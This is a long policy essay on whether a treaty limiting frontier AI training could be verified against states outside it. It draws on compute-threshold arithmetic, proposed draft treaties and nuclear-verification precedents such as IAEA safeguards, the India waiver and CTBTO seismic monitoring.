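# Can a treaty on frontier AI be verified against states that never join it?

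## The question, the proposed treaties and the terms needed to judge them

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models at great expense. Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit or halt their development, but no state has signed one. If states do sign, some others will probably stay out, and the members will want to know whether those outside are building models that the treaty forbids its members to build.

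A member is a state bound by the treaty. A non-party is a state that has never joined and has no obligations under it. A withdrawn party is a state that joined and later left. It is somewhat easier to verify than a non-party, because the other members keep whatever it declared before leaving. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and acquired nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined and then announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Verification usually means establishing whether a state keeps to a limit it has accepted. A non-party has accepted no limit, so verifying it means finding out whether it does what the treaty forbids its members to do.

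Many treaties can work with a few countries outside them, but people who want to halt frontier AI think a treaty to do so could not. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further off can accept knowing less about what outsiders are doing.

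### What building a frontier model takes

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, up to trillions of them, using a very large body of data until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) this takes. AI chips are processors built for this kind of calculation. Computing hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. One H100 can carry out about 990 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision that treaty drafters use.

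Frontier development takes thousands of these chips. They sit in data centres, which need cooling and a large electricity supply. A single H100 draws up to 700 watts, not counting the rest of the building. Nearly every proposal for verifying an AI treaty starts from chips, buildings and power because they are physical, expensive and hard to do without.

Researchers and algorithms leave much less to observe than hardware does, so any search for outsiders' programmes is in practice a search for hardware. The main worry is hidden compute, meaning AI chips whose location or use the members do not know. A data centre can be visible in commercial satellite images and still count as hidden compute if nobody outside can tell what its chips are doing. Better algorithms and data draw more capability from the same amount of compute, so hardware that poses little danger now may pose more in a few years.

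### The proposed treaties

The most detailed proposal is a full draft agreement in a November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation that has long warned that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. The proposal is the reference case for what follows, mainly because it includes numbers.

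Those numbers are compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute, or of hardware in one place, above which a treaty's rules apply. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The proposal would also require any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

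The ban would apply well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both of these 2025 models were already above the threshold. They deliberately set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high a far worse mistake than one that is too low. They also concede that models trained at the limit will grow more capable as algorithms improve.

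*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to this text. It uses the same limits and adds some definitions. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds the hardware limit. The draft also sets a stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

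Some arithmetic shows how these limits fit together. Suppose that chips reach half their peak speed in practice, the share that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Then:

| Training compute | Rule for members | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring above this | about 2 weeks | about 6 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban on post-training above this (annotated draft only) | about 5 months | about 2 days |
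| 10^24 FLOP | ban on all training above this | about 4 years | about 3 weeks |

The hardware limit works well against training from scratch, since a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need four years to break the ban. It works less well against post-training, where the same cluster could exceed the cap in five months. This matters for states outside the treaty because they could start from one of the many strong models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) developers have published.

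The table also shows why the treaty's own limits don't determine what members would need to detect in non-parties. A non-party could keep one modern server in a basement, which no member could do without monitoring. No satellite would ever find that server, but few people would worry about it. Members would care about programmes large enough to matter, and they would have to judge that size separately.

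The MIRI scheme would restrict research as well as compute, because algorithms could keep improving under a cap on training. The restrictions would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and would be policed through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. For states that refuse to join, Scher and colleagues propose measures ranging from export controls and sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project.

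The two texts propose different governing councils. The report's executive council would begin with only the United States and China and could expand. The annotated draft proposes a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, to oversee a new inspectorate called the International Superintelligence Agency. Neither text comes from a government. The annotated draft disclaims expertise in international law and calls many of its figures guesses, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

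Other proposals are less detailed. In September 2025, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts signed an open letter asking for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). That deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached such an agreement.

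### What a state outside the treaty owes

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 is the standard statement of treaty law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, one that is not a party, without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that a third state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. It nevertheless regards many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states without any treaty, and the rule on third states is among the most settled in international law. The UN Security Council offers one way around the rule, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those decisions, so the Council could not be used against any of the five, and probably not against their close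 allies.

A state that has not joined the treaty breaks no promise if it trains a model a hundred times over the limit, so members cannot accuse it of a violation as they could a fellow member. It also has no obligation to tell them anything.

Verification of members depends on their consent, so a large amount of information is lost when a state does not join. Under the annotated draft, each member would have to find and inventory every cluster above the hardware limit within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and move it into declared facilities open to physical inspection. Before a training run in the monitored band, a member would hand over all of the training code and an estimate of the compute, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and supply copies of the model on request. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to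 the chips, since the first task is to tell whether the chips are training new models or running old ones.

Scher and colleagues also list the means by which a coalition would locate existing chips: supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, state intelligence, open-source research, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site at another party's request) and whistleblowers. Mandatory reporting and challenge inspections cannot be used against a non-party. Supply-chain tracking still works for the part of the chain that runs through members' territory, and power monitoring works only where it can be done from a distance. The remaining methods rely heavily on national technical means, which are the satellites, intercepts and other sensors that a state operates itself without the observed state's consent. The annotated draft counts cyber operations among them.

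Arms controllers distinguish two kinds of confidence. The first is confidence that a known site does what its owner declared. The second, completeness, is confidence that nothing relevant has been left out of the count. Completeness is harder to establish, even for states inside a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pursues both through safeguards, its system of inspection and accounting, which covers all nuclear material in some states and only named items in others. The distinction matters most for outsiders, because a state that never joined an AI treaty would have made no declaration to test for completeness. The treaty's members would have to build the count themselves, from outside that state, and then judge how much it missed.

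### Who might stay outside, as of December 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the opening of the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Press and campaign accounts often say it had the backing of 22 countries, including *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk campaign group. The official text carries 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so 20 countries and the Commission had signed at launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, and the list remained open. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed at launch. The United States and China did not, nor did Britain,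 France, India, Japan, Russia or South Korea.

The appeal's signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for common standards. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not ask for a limit on training.

Separately that week, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", the term the two leaders had agreed to use for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree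 to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit at once, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. In AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention the separate dialogue due that month, and it is unclear whether it took place. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Ten days earlier, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had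 committed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, as set out in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

None of these is a verified treaty, and none gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre in another country. The September appeal asks states to consider an institution, the incident channel depends on each side choosing to report, and the Paris text covers how to test models but does not cap building them.

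Judging by stated policy, the United States is the country most likely to stay out of any global treaty. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China is not opposed to oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but willingness to discuss oversight does not imply willingness to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues instead assume that the United States and China would lead a treaty together, and that their combined influence, along with sanctions on reluctant states, would bring in nearly every other country.

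The detection problem depends on which of these scenarios comes about. If the United States stayed out, members would have little need for satellites to learn that American companies were training models above 10^24 FLOP, because the companies advertise their new models. Members would struggle to detect secret work, and would have to look for it without American intelligence. If both powers joined, members would control most of the world's best sensors, and the main concern would be smaller states outside the treaty, which would have fewer chips and more reason to hide them.

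## How much hidden computing matters, and in which countries

Whether a state outside the treaty can be verified depends on how large a programme the members need to find, how early and with how much certainty. The members have to decide this first, as nuclear inspectors did for their own field decades ago.

### The nuclear model

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon.

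The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that it has already built the necessary plants and practised the process. The work would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, one to three months from irradiated reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Under the timeliness goals in the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary, inspectors should detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a compromise, because a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts sooner than that.

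According to the 2001 edition, when inspectors decide how much material to measure, they aim for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, and they usually keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

These figures depend on political judgement as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because the agency is chronically short of money, any change becomes a political fight among its member states. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. According to an article in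 War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty its government should accept.

An AI version would need the same three parts: an amount of training compute, a deadline and a probability of detection. Treaty proposals have concentrated on the amount.

### From training compute to chips, time and power

One formula connects a compute threshold to things that someone could look for:

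training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, is reasonably put at 40% for a large training run, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. At the H100's peak of 989 × 10^12 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, one chip then gets through about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could mean 1,000 chips for 29 days or 100 chips for ten months. (The earlier table of treaty limits assumed 50%, which is why it gave three weeks for 1,000 chips.)

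Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt in practice, or 10 megawatts (MW) per 10,000 chips. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%, and the last column below uses Parshall's middle figure of 60%.

| Training compute | Chip-days | One way to do it | Power before cooling | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
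| 10^23 FLOP | 2,900 | 100 H100s for 29 days | 0.1 MW | 0.16 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 H100s for 29 days | 1 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 1,000 H100s for 293 days | 1 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 10,000 H100s for 293 days | 10 MW | 16 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 40,000 H100s for 2 years | 40 MW | 64 MW |

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta spent 54 days training the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. As a rough check, the formula gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for that run. The cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. A secret site with few technicians and no easy access to spare parts would probably take longer than the table suggests.

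Parshall estimates that 10^27 FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 chips, half the number in the table. Like the table, Parshall assumes 40% utilisation, but has the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at 1,979 × 10^12 operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Each operation is less exact, but the MIRI draft would still count it in full, because its rule uses either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Scher and colleagues also use 8-bit arithmetic in their timings, and find that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, rather than the four that 16-bit arithmetic would take. Anyone designing a search under the draft's rule should therefore use the lower chip count.

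Newer hardware also reduces the electricity needed. By Parshall's figures, Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers need roughly half the power of H100s for the same performance. A two-year run of 10^27 FLOP could then draw about 10 MW before cooling, compared with 40 MW in the table. An estimate of how much power members should look for is of little use unless it states which chips and precision it assumes.

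### Why a slow run can be worth doing

The table lists a 1 MW facility twice, once completing 10^24 FLOP in a month and once completing 10^25 FLOP in ten months. A small site can therefore train a large model if it runs for long enough. Companies today rarely benefit from training this slowly, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods will finish first.

Parshall uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting: T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I). The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, each expressed as a logarithm. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Parshall assumes that under a treaty like MIRI's, hardware performance per dollar would grow by 6% a year, algorithmic efficiency by 50% and spending by 3%. T is then about 740 days,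 which is the source of the two-year window.

Finishing 10^27 FLOP in four and a half months would take more than 200,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, while finishing it in two years takes 40,000. A treaty that slowed the field would make the longer run more worthwhile, so members would have to find a facility one-fifth the size, though they would have longer to find it. The growth rates under such a treaty are guesses, and a non-party would be free to pursue the algorithmic research that members had given up. If its methods improved quickly, it would have less reason to spend two years training one model, but it would get more out of each chip.

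The chips also don't have to share a building. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and periodically exchange updates. Parshall calculates that over two years a 10^26 run would need a single site of 2,048 H100s or about 130 sites of 16. A 10^27 run would need 12 of the larger sites or about 1,300 of the smaller ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's own draft agreement did not adequately address this threat. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had warned that inspectors might have to cover sites with only hundreds or low thousands of chips. Members therefore need to estimate a non-party's total hardware as well as the size of its largest site.

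### Which threshold to use

The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on how much hidden computing matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that four specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute). Two of the four also cap how fast a computing cluster may run. The conversions into H100s below use 16-bit speeds, and the last column again assumes 40% utilisation.

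| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Cap on speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 40 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | 400 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second (about 10,000 H100s) | 40,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100s) | 40,000 |

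In *A Narrow Path*, the cap on computing speed is the main constraint. A cluster running at that cap would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the practical limit on any single cluster is much lower.

The last column shows that whether outsiders can be verified depends on the compute limit. A programme of 40,000 H100s occupies one or more large industrial sites and draws tens of megawatts, well above the roughly 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. A programme of 40 H100s fits in a room. No known method can assure members that a non-party is respecting the 10^24 limit, while assurance about a 10^27 limit would be difficult but conceivable.

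Training runs just above 10^24 FLOP may not be worth finding. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025, many of them with published weights. A non-party that used the same methods to train another from scratch would gain little beyond what it could download. The European Union's AI Act treats training above 10^25 FLOP as a sign of "systemic risk" but does not forbid it. Even models above 10^26 FLOP are no longer rare. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first and projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80.

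A government that considers today's models tolerable could reasonably look for training runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and ignore smaller ones. A government that shares MIRI's fears would find this too lax, mainly because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. For the first few years of a treaty, the higher threshold seems more sensible for non-parties, if only because members could act on it. They would have to lower it as methods improved, and it would miss post-training of downloaded models from the start.

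The probability of detection also needs a target. Parshall aims for a 95% chance of finding at least part of a covert network within two years, and adds a simple model of deterrence. A rational government goes ahead with a secret programme if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a non-party values a frontier model at three times the penalty it expects, it will build one unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 75%. If it values the model at nine times the penalty, that threshold rises to 90%. Members therefore need the most certainty about the states with the most to gain. A non-party would also find the penalty harder to predict than a cheating member would, because it has to guess what the members would be willing to do.

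### Three kinds of non-party

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an AI agreement is safe from outsiders only if they are "sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked". How far behind a state is depends largely on the chips it already has, because they determine how long it would take to build a model once it decided to. The amount of hidden computing that matters, and the deadline for finding it, therefore differ between non-parties.

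Members would have the least time to respond to a state that leads in AI or makes its own chips, which in practice means the United States or China. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity under American control. Koopmanschap and Barten report that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each Chinese chip matched an H100, a two-year training run of 10^27 FLOP would need 40,000 chips, less than 4% of the national stock, and the whole stock could finish the same run in 26 days.

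When members already know that a state outside the treaty has enough hardware to build a forbidden model, they need to find out how it is using a small fraction of that hardware. They would have weeks to do so, as with plutonium metal, and evidence that arrived after training began might come too late to use. Members would have to rely on signs of preparation, and otherwise assume that the state could build a forbidden model whenever it chose.

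A state with its own chip industry can also replace and expand its stock of chips regardless of members' export policies. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, so members would probably know where the plants were. Members would still have to estimate how many chips the plants made and where those chips went.

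A rich country that imports its chips, such as a Gulf state, is a more promising case. It has money and electricity but no advanced chip industry. At the 2025 price used in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million and 40,000 about $1.25 billion, not counting buildings and power. Many governments could afford that, but importers would have to buy from a supply chain that treaty members might largely control, and the MIRI draft would have members refuse almost all chip sales to non-parties.

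For an importer, members would therefore need to detect an unaccounted-for stock of several thousand to tens of thousands of chips. The most important count would be on the day the treaty took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if members stopped new chips from leaking out, they would need to search for hidden capacity only at that point. How soon members must detect a secret run depends on what the importer had bought by then. A state starting a secret 40,000-chip site would need time to build it and then up to two years to train. A state that already had 100,000 H100s in ordinary commercial use could switch them to a single run and reach 10^27 FLOP in 293 days. Assessments every three months, close to the IAEA's schedule for irradiated fuel, would give members about three chances to notice the switch.

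Small states that host foreign firms or researchers pose a different problem, because their governments may own no AI chips and may not know what their guests are doing. If a foreign company builds a large data centre there, members can treat the country as an importer. If researchers there rent chips in a member state, the members' monitoring should catch a forbidden run. The MIRI draft allows such rentals for this reason, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban them.

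The remaining case is a small team using a small cluster to improve a model it has downloaded. With 100 H100s, the team would reach the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in 29 days. The chips would cost about $3 million and draw 0.1 MW before cooling. Members could hardly expect to find a cluster this small from outside, and a month would leave them little time to respond.

Members might detect a hidden project more easily by watching people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and the number who could lead it may be far smaller. The annotated draft's *Article IX* cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large compute budget at "sub-150". If several of them moved to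 the same small country, members could be warned before any chips were running.

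## How the nuclear regime deals with states outside it

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Three nuclear-armed states never joined it. India and Pakistan have tested weapons and openly say they have them, while Israel neither confirms nor denies having any. South Sudan, independent since 2011, is usually listed as a fourth non-party, but it has no nuclear programme to inspect. The treaty's members have been trying to monitor and slow the programmes of India, Pakistan and Israel for more than fifty years.

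### Inspecting only what the state agrees to show

States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. For non-parties, the IAEA uses an older kind of agreement, called INFCIRC/66 after the circular that sets out its terms. A state with such an agreement accepts inspection of what the IAEA calls "specified facilities or materials", so that the agency can check that they serve no military purpose. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the circular, which dates from 1965 and took its present form in 1968.

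These item-specific safeguards often begin when a supplier agrees to build a reactor or deliver fuel on condition that inspectors can monitor it. The obligation then extends to any plutonium the reactor produces, but the state's other facilities stay closed to inspectors. In Israel, inspectors visit a small research reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona, the presumed source of the plutonium in Israeli weapons. In Pakistan, they visit the power stations at Karachi and Chashma but not the enrichment plant at Kahuta or the plutonium-producing reactors at Khushab. The IAEA's member states have long pressed Israel to open its other facilities. A United Nations (2025) background paper cites a 1988 resolution that requested a study "pending the acceptance by Israel" of safeguards on all its facilities, which Israel has still not accepted.

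Even at the named facilities, inspectors have limited rights. The text of India's agreement (IAEA, 2008) lets them examine any item it covers, but the agency must keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion about anything else in those countries, so the finding would hold even if their arsenals were growing at other sites. Even for 92 states with safeguards on all their nuclear material, the agency could confirm only that the material they had declared was still in peaceful use.

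The IAEA searches for undeclared activity in member states, using a method described in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by its director general. Analysts map every route by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, including routes that use a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. They class routes of two years or less as near-term and routes of five years or more as long-term, and give more attention to the shorter and more sensitive ones. By mid-2025, the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all with the strongest type of inspection agreement. It had not yet assessed how the method might apply to states with INFCIRC/66 agreements.

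Much of that analysis is desk work on a state's industry and skills, which requires no one's permission. Members of an AI treaty could similarly use a non-party's known chip stock, imports and power supply to estimate how long it would take to assemble 40,000 H100s. But they could not then send inspectors to check.

Item-specific inspection could also be useful for AI. A non-party that wanted to buy chips might let inspectors monitor the data centre housing them. How much members learned would depend on what the state had beyond the inspected items. India mines uranium and builds its own reactors, so inspecting the imported ones does not affect its weapons programme. A country without a chip industry would have few uninspected chips, apart from any it had smuggled in or bought before the treaty.

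### Making trade conditional

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless that material is under safeguards. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, Israel and Pakistan fall under this rule regardless of any weapons they have. But suppliers long read the article as covering only the goods they sold, so they could sell an inspected reactor to a non-member that also ran an uninspected reactor of its own.

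In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for nuclear trade. In 1992, the group adopted a much stricter condition, full-scope safeguards, under which members would sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. A state could in principle meet that condition without joining the treaty, but not while it had a weapons programme.

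The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are political commitments that each government implements through its own export laws. They depend on nearly all capable suppliers taking part and interpreting the rules the same way. China joined in 2004 and went on building power reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement it had made before joining covered them. Other members objected but could not stop the sales.

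The restrictions did hurt India. By 2008, its power reactors were running at roughly half their capacity, mainly because its own mines could not supply enough uranium. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted the restrictions that year, Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The restrictions had also pushed India to design and build its own reactors and fuel plants, over which foreign suppliers have no leverage. Refusing to sell AI chips to a large non-party could likewise slow it for some years but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, whose output treaty members could not count or cut off.

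### The exemption for India

India escaped the full-scope rule through a deal it announced with the United States in July 2005. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection, while the United States would work to change the trade rules. In its 2006 separation plan, India counted 22 power reactors in operation or under construction and offered to place 14 of them under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had insisted on it, so the plan added eight. The remaining eight of the 22 stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

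India also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors count as civilian, which matters more as its fleet grows. The country now operates 24 power reactors and is building nine more, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026).

India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (2008) follows the INFCIRC/66 model and covers only civilian facilities. Its preamble reserves India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, and critics feared that India could use this wording to withdraw reactors from inspection. India later added an Additional Protocol. In most countries, such a protocol gives inspectors access to undeclared locations, but India's omits that access and mainly requires it to report nuclear exports.

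The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement (RIA Novosti, *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India*, 2008), but the group approved the exemption on 6 September. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's promises, which included continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, bringing its export controls into line with the group's and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. In return, suppliers could trade with India's inspected civilian facilities despite the full-scope rule. The peace organisation WILPF says that six governments had openly opposed the exemption and that the United States used strong-arm pressure on them.

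The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for stronger treaties, called the decision a "disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). Critics objected that India had gained access to nuclear trade, the treaty's main civilian benefit, without giving up its weapons, while states that had renounced weapons to join got nothing extra. They also said imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for military use. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and was refused.

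Supporters replied that India was never going to disarm, and that more inspections and better export controls were preferable to nothing. That is a reasonable defence of the deal as diplomacy, but the deal achieved little as verification. Inspectors gained access to eight more power reactors, but not to the facilities members most wanted to know about. The charge that the deal rewarded staying out also seems fair, since India did not have to shut down any military facilities. If an AI treaty barred chip sales to non-parties, a large market like India could reasonably expect a similar exemption, and would then have less reason to join.

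### Sensors around a state that never signed

Members have been far more successful at detecting nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all of them, but it takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

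The signatories built the treaty's monitoring network anyway, through a preparatory body called the CTBTO. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, and 14 of 16 planned laboratories. The full network will have 170 seismic stations, which record shock waves in the ground, 11 that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty of those 80 are also meant to measure radioactive gases. The CTBTO's total budget for 2025 was about $139 million.

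North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, and the network recorded all of them. The yields below, in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), are 2018 estimates by Yao and colleagues, as listed in *North Korea Nuclear Tests* on the seismology site core-man.

| Test | Estimated yield (kilotons) | What the network recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 | signals at 22 stations; radioactive xenon in Canada two weeks later |
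| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | signals at 61 stations; no xenon |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | signals at 96 stations; xenon in Japan and Russia about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | seismic signals; xenon in Japan six weeks later, of uncertain origin |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | seismic signals |
| 3 September 2017 | 109 ± 49 | signals at more than 100 stations |

According to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, its monitoring network was only about 60% operational in 2006 but still detected North Korea's test that year, an explosion of about half a kiloton. As signatories added stations, the network located later tests more precisely. The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) puts the area in which each test must have taken place at 880 square kilometres in 2006, 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013. Member states had data on the 2013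 test before North Korea announced it, and a full analysis by the following day.

Measuring the size of an explosion is harder than detecting it, because small errors in measuring the shaking become large errors in yield. For North Korea's 2017 test, South Carolina Public Radio (2017) reported independent estimates of 120 to 160 kilotons, while the CTBTO's range was 100 to 600 kilotons.

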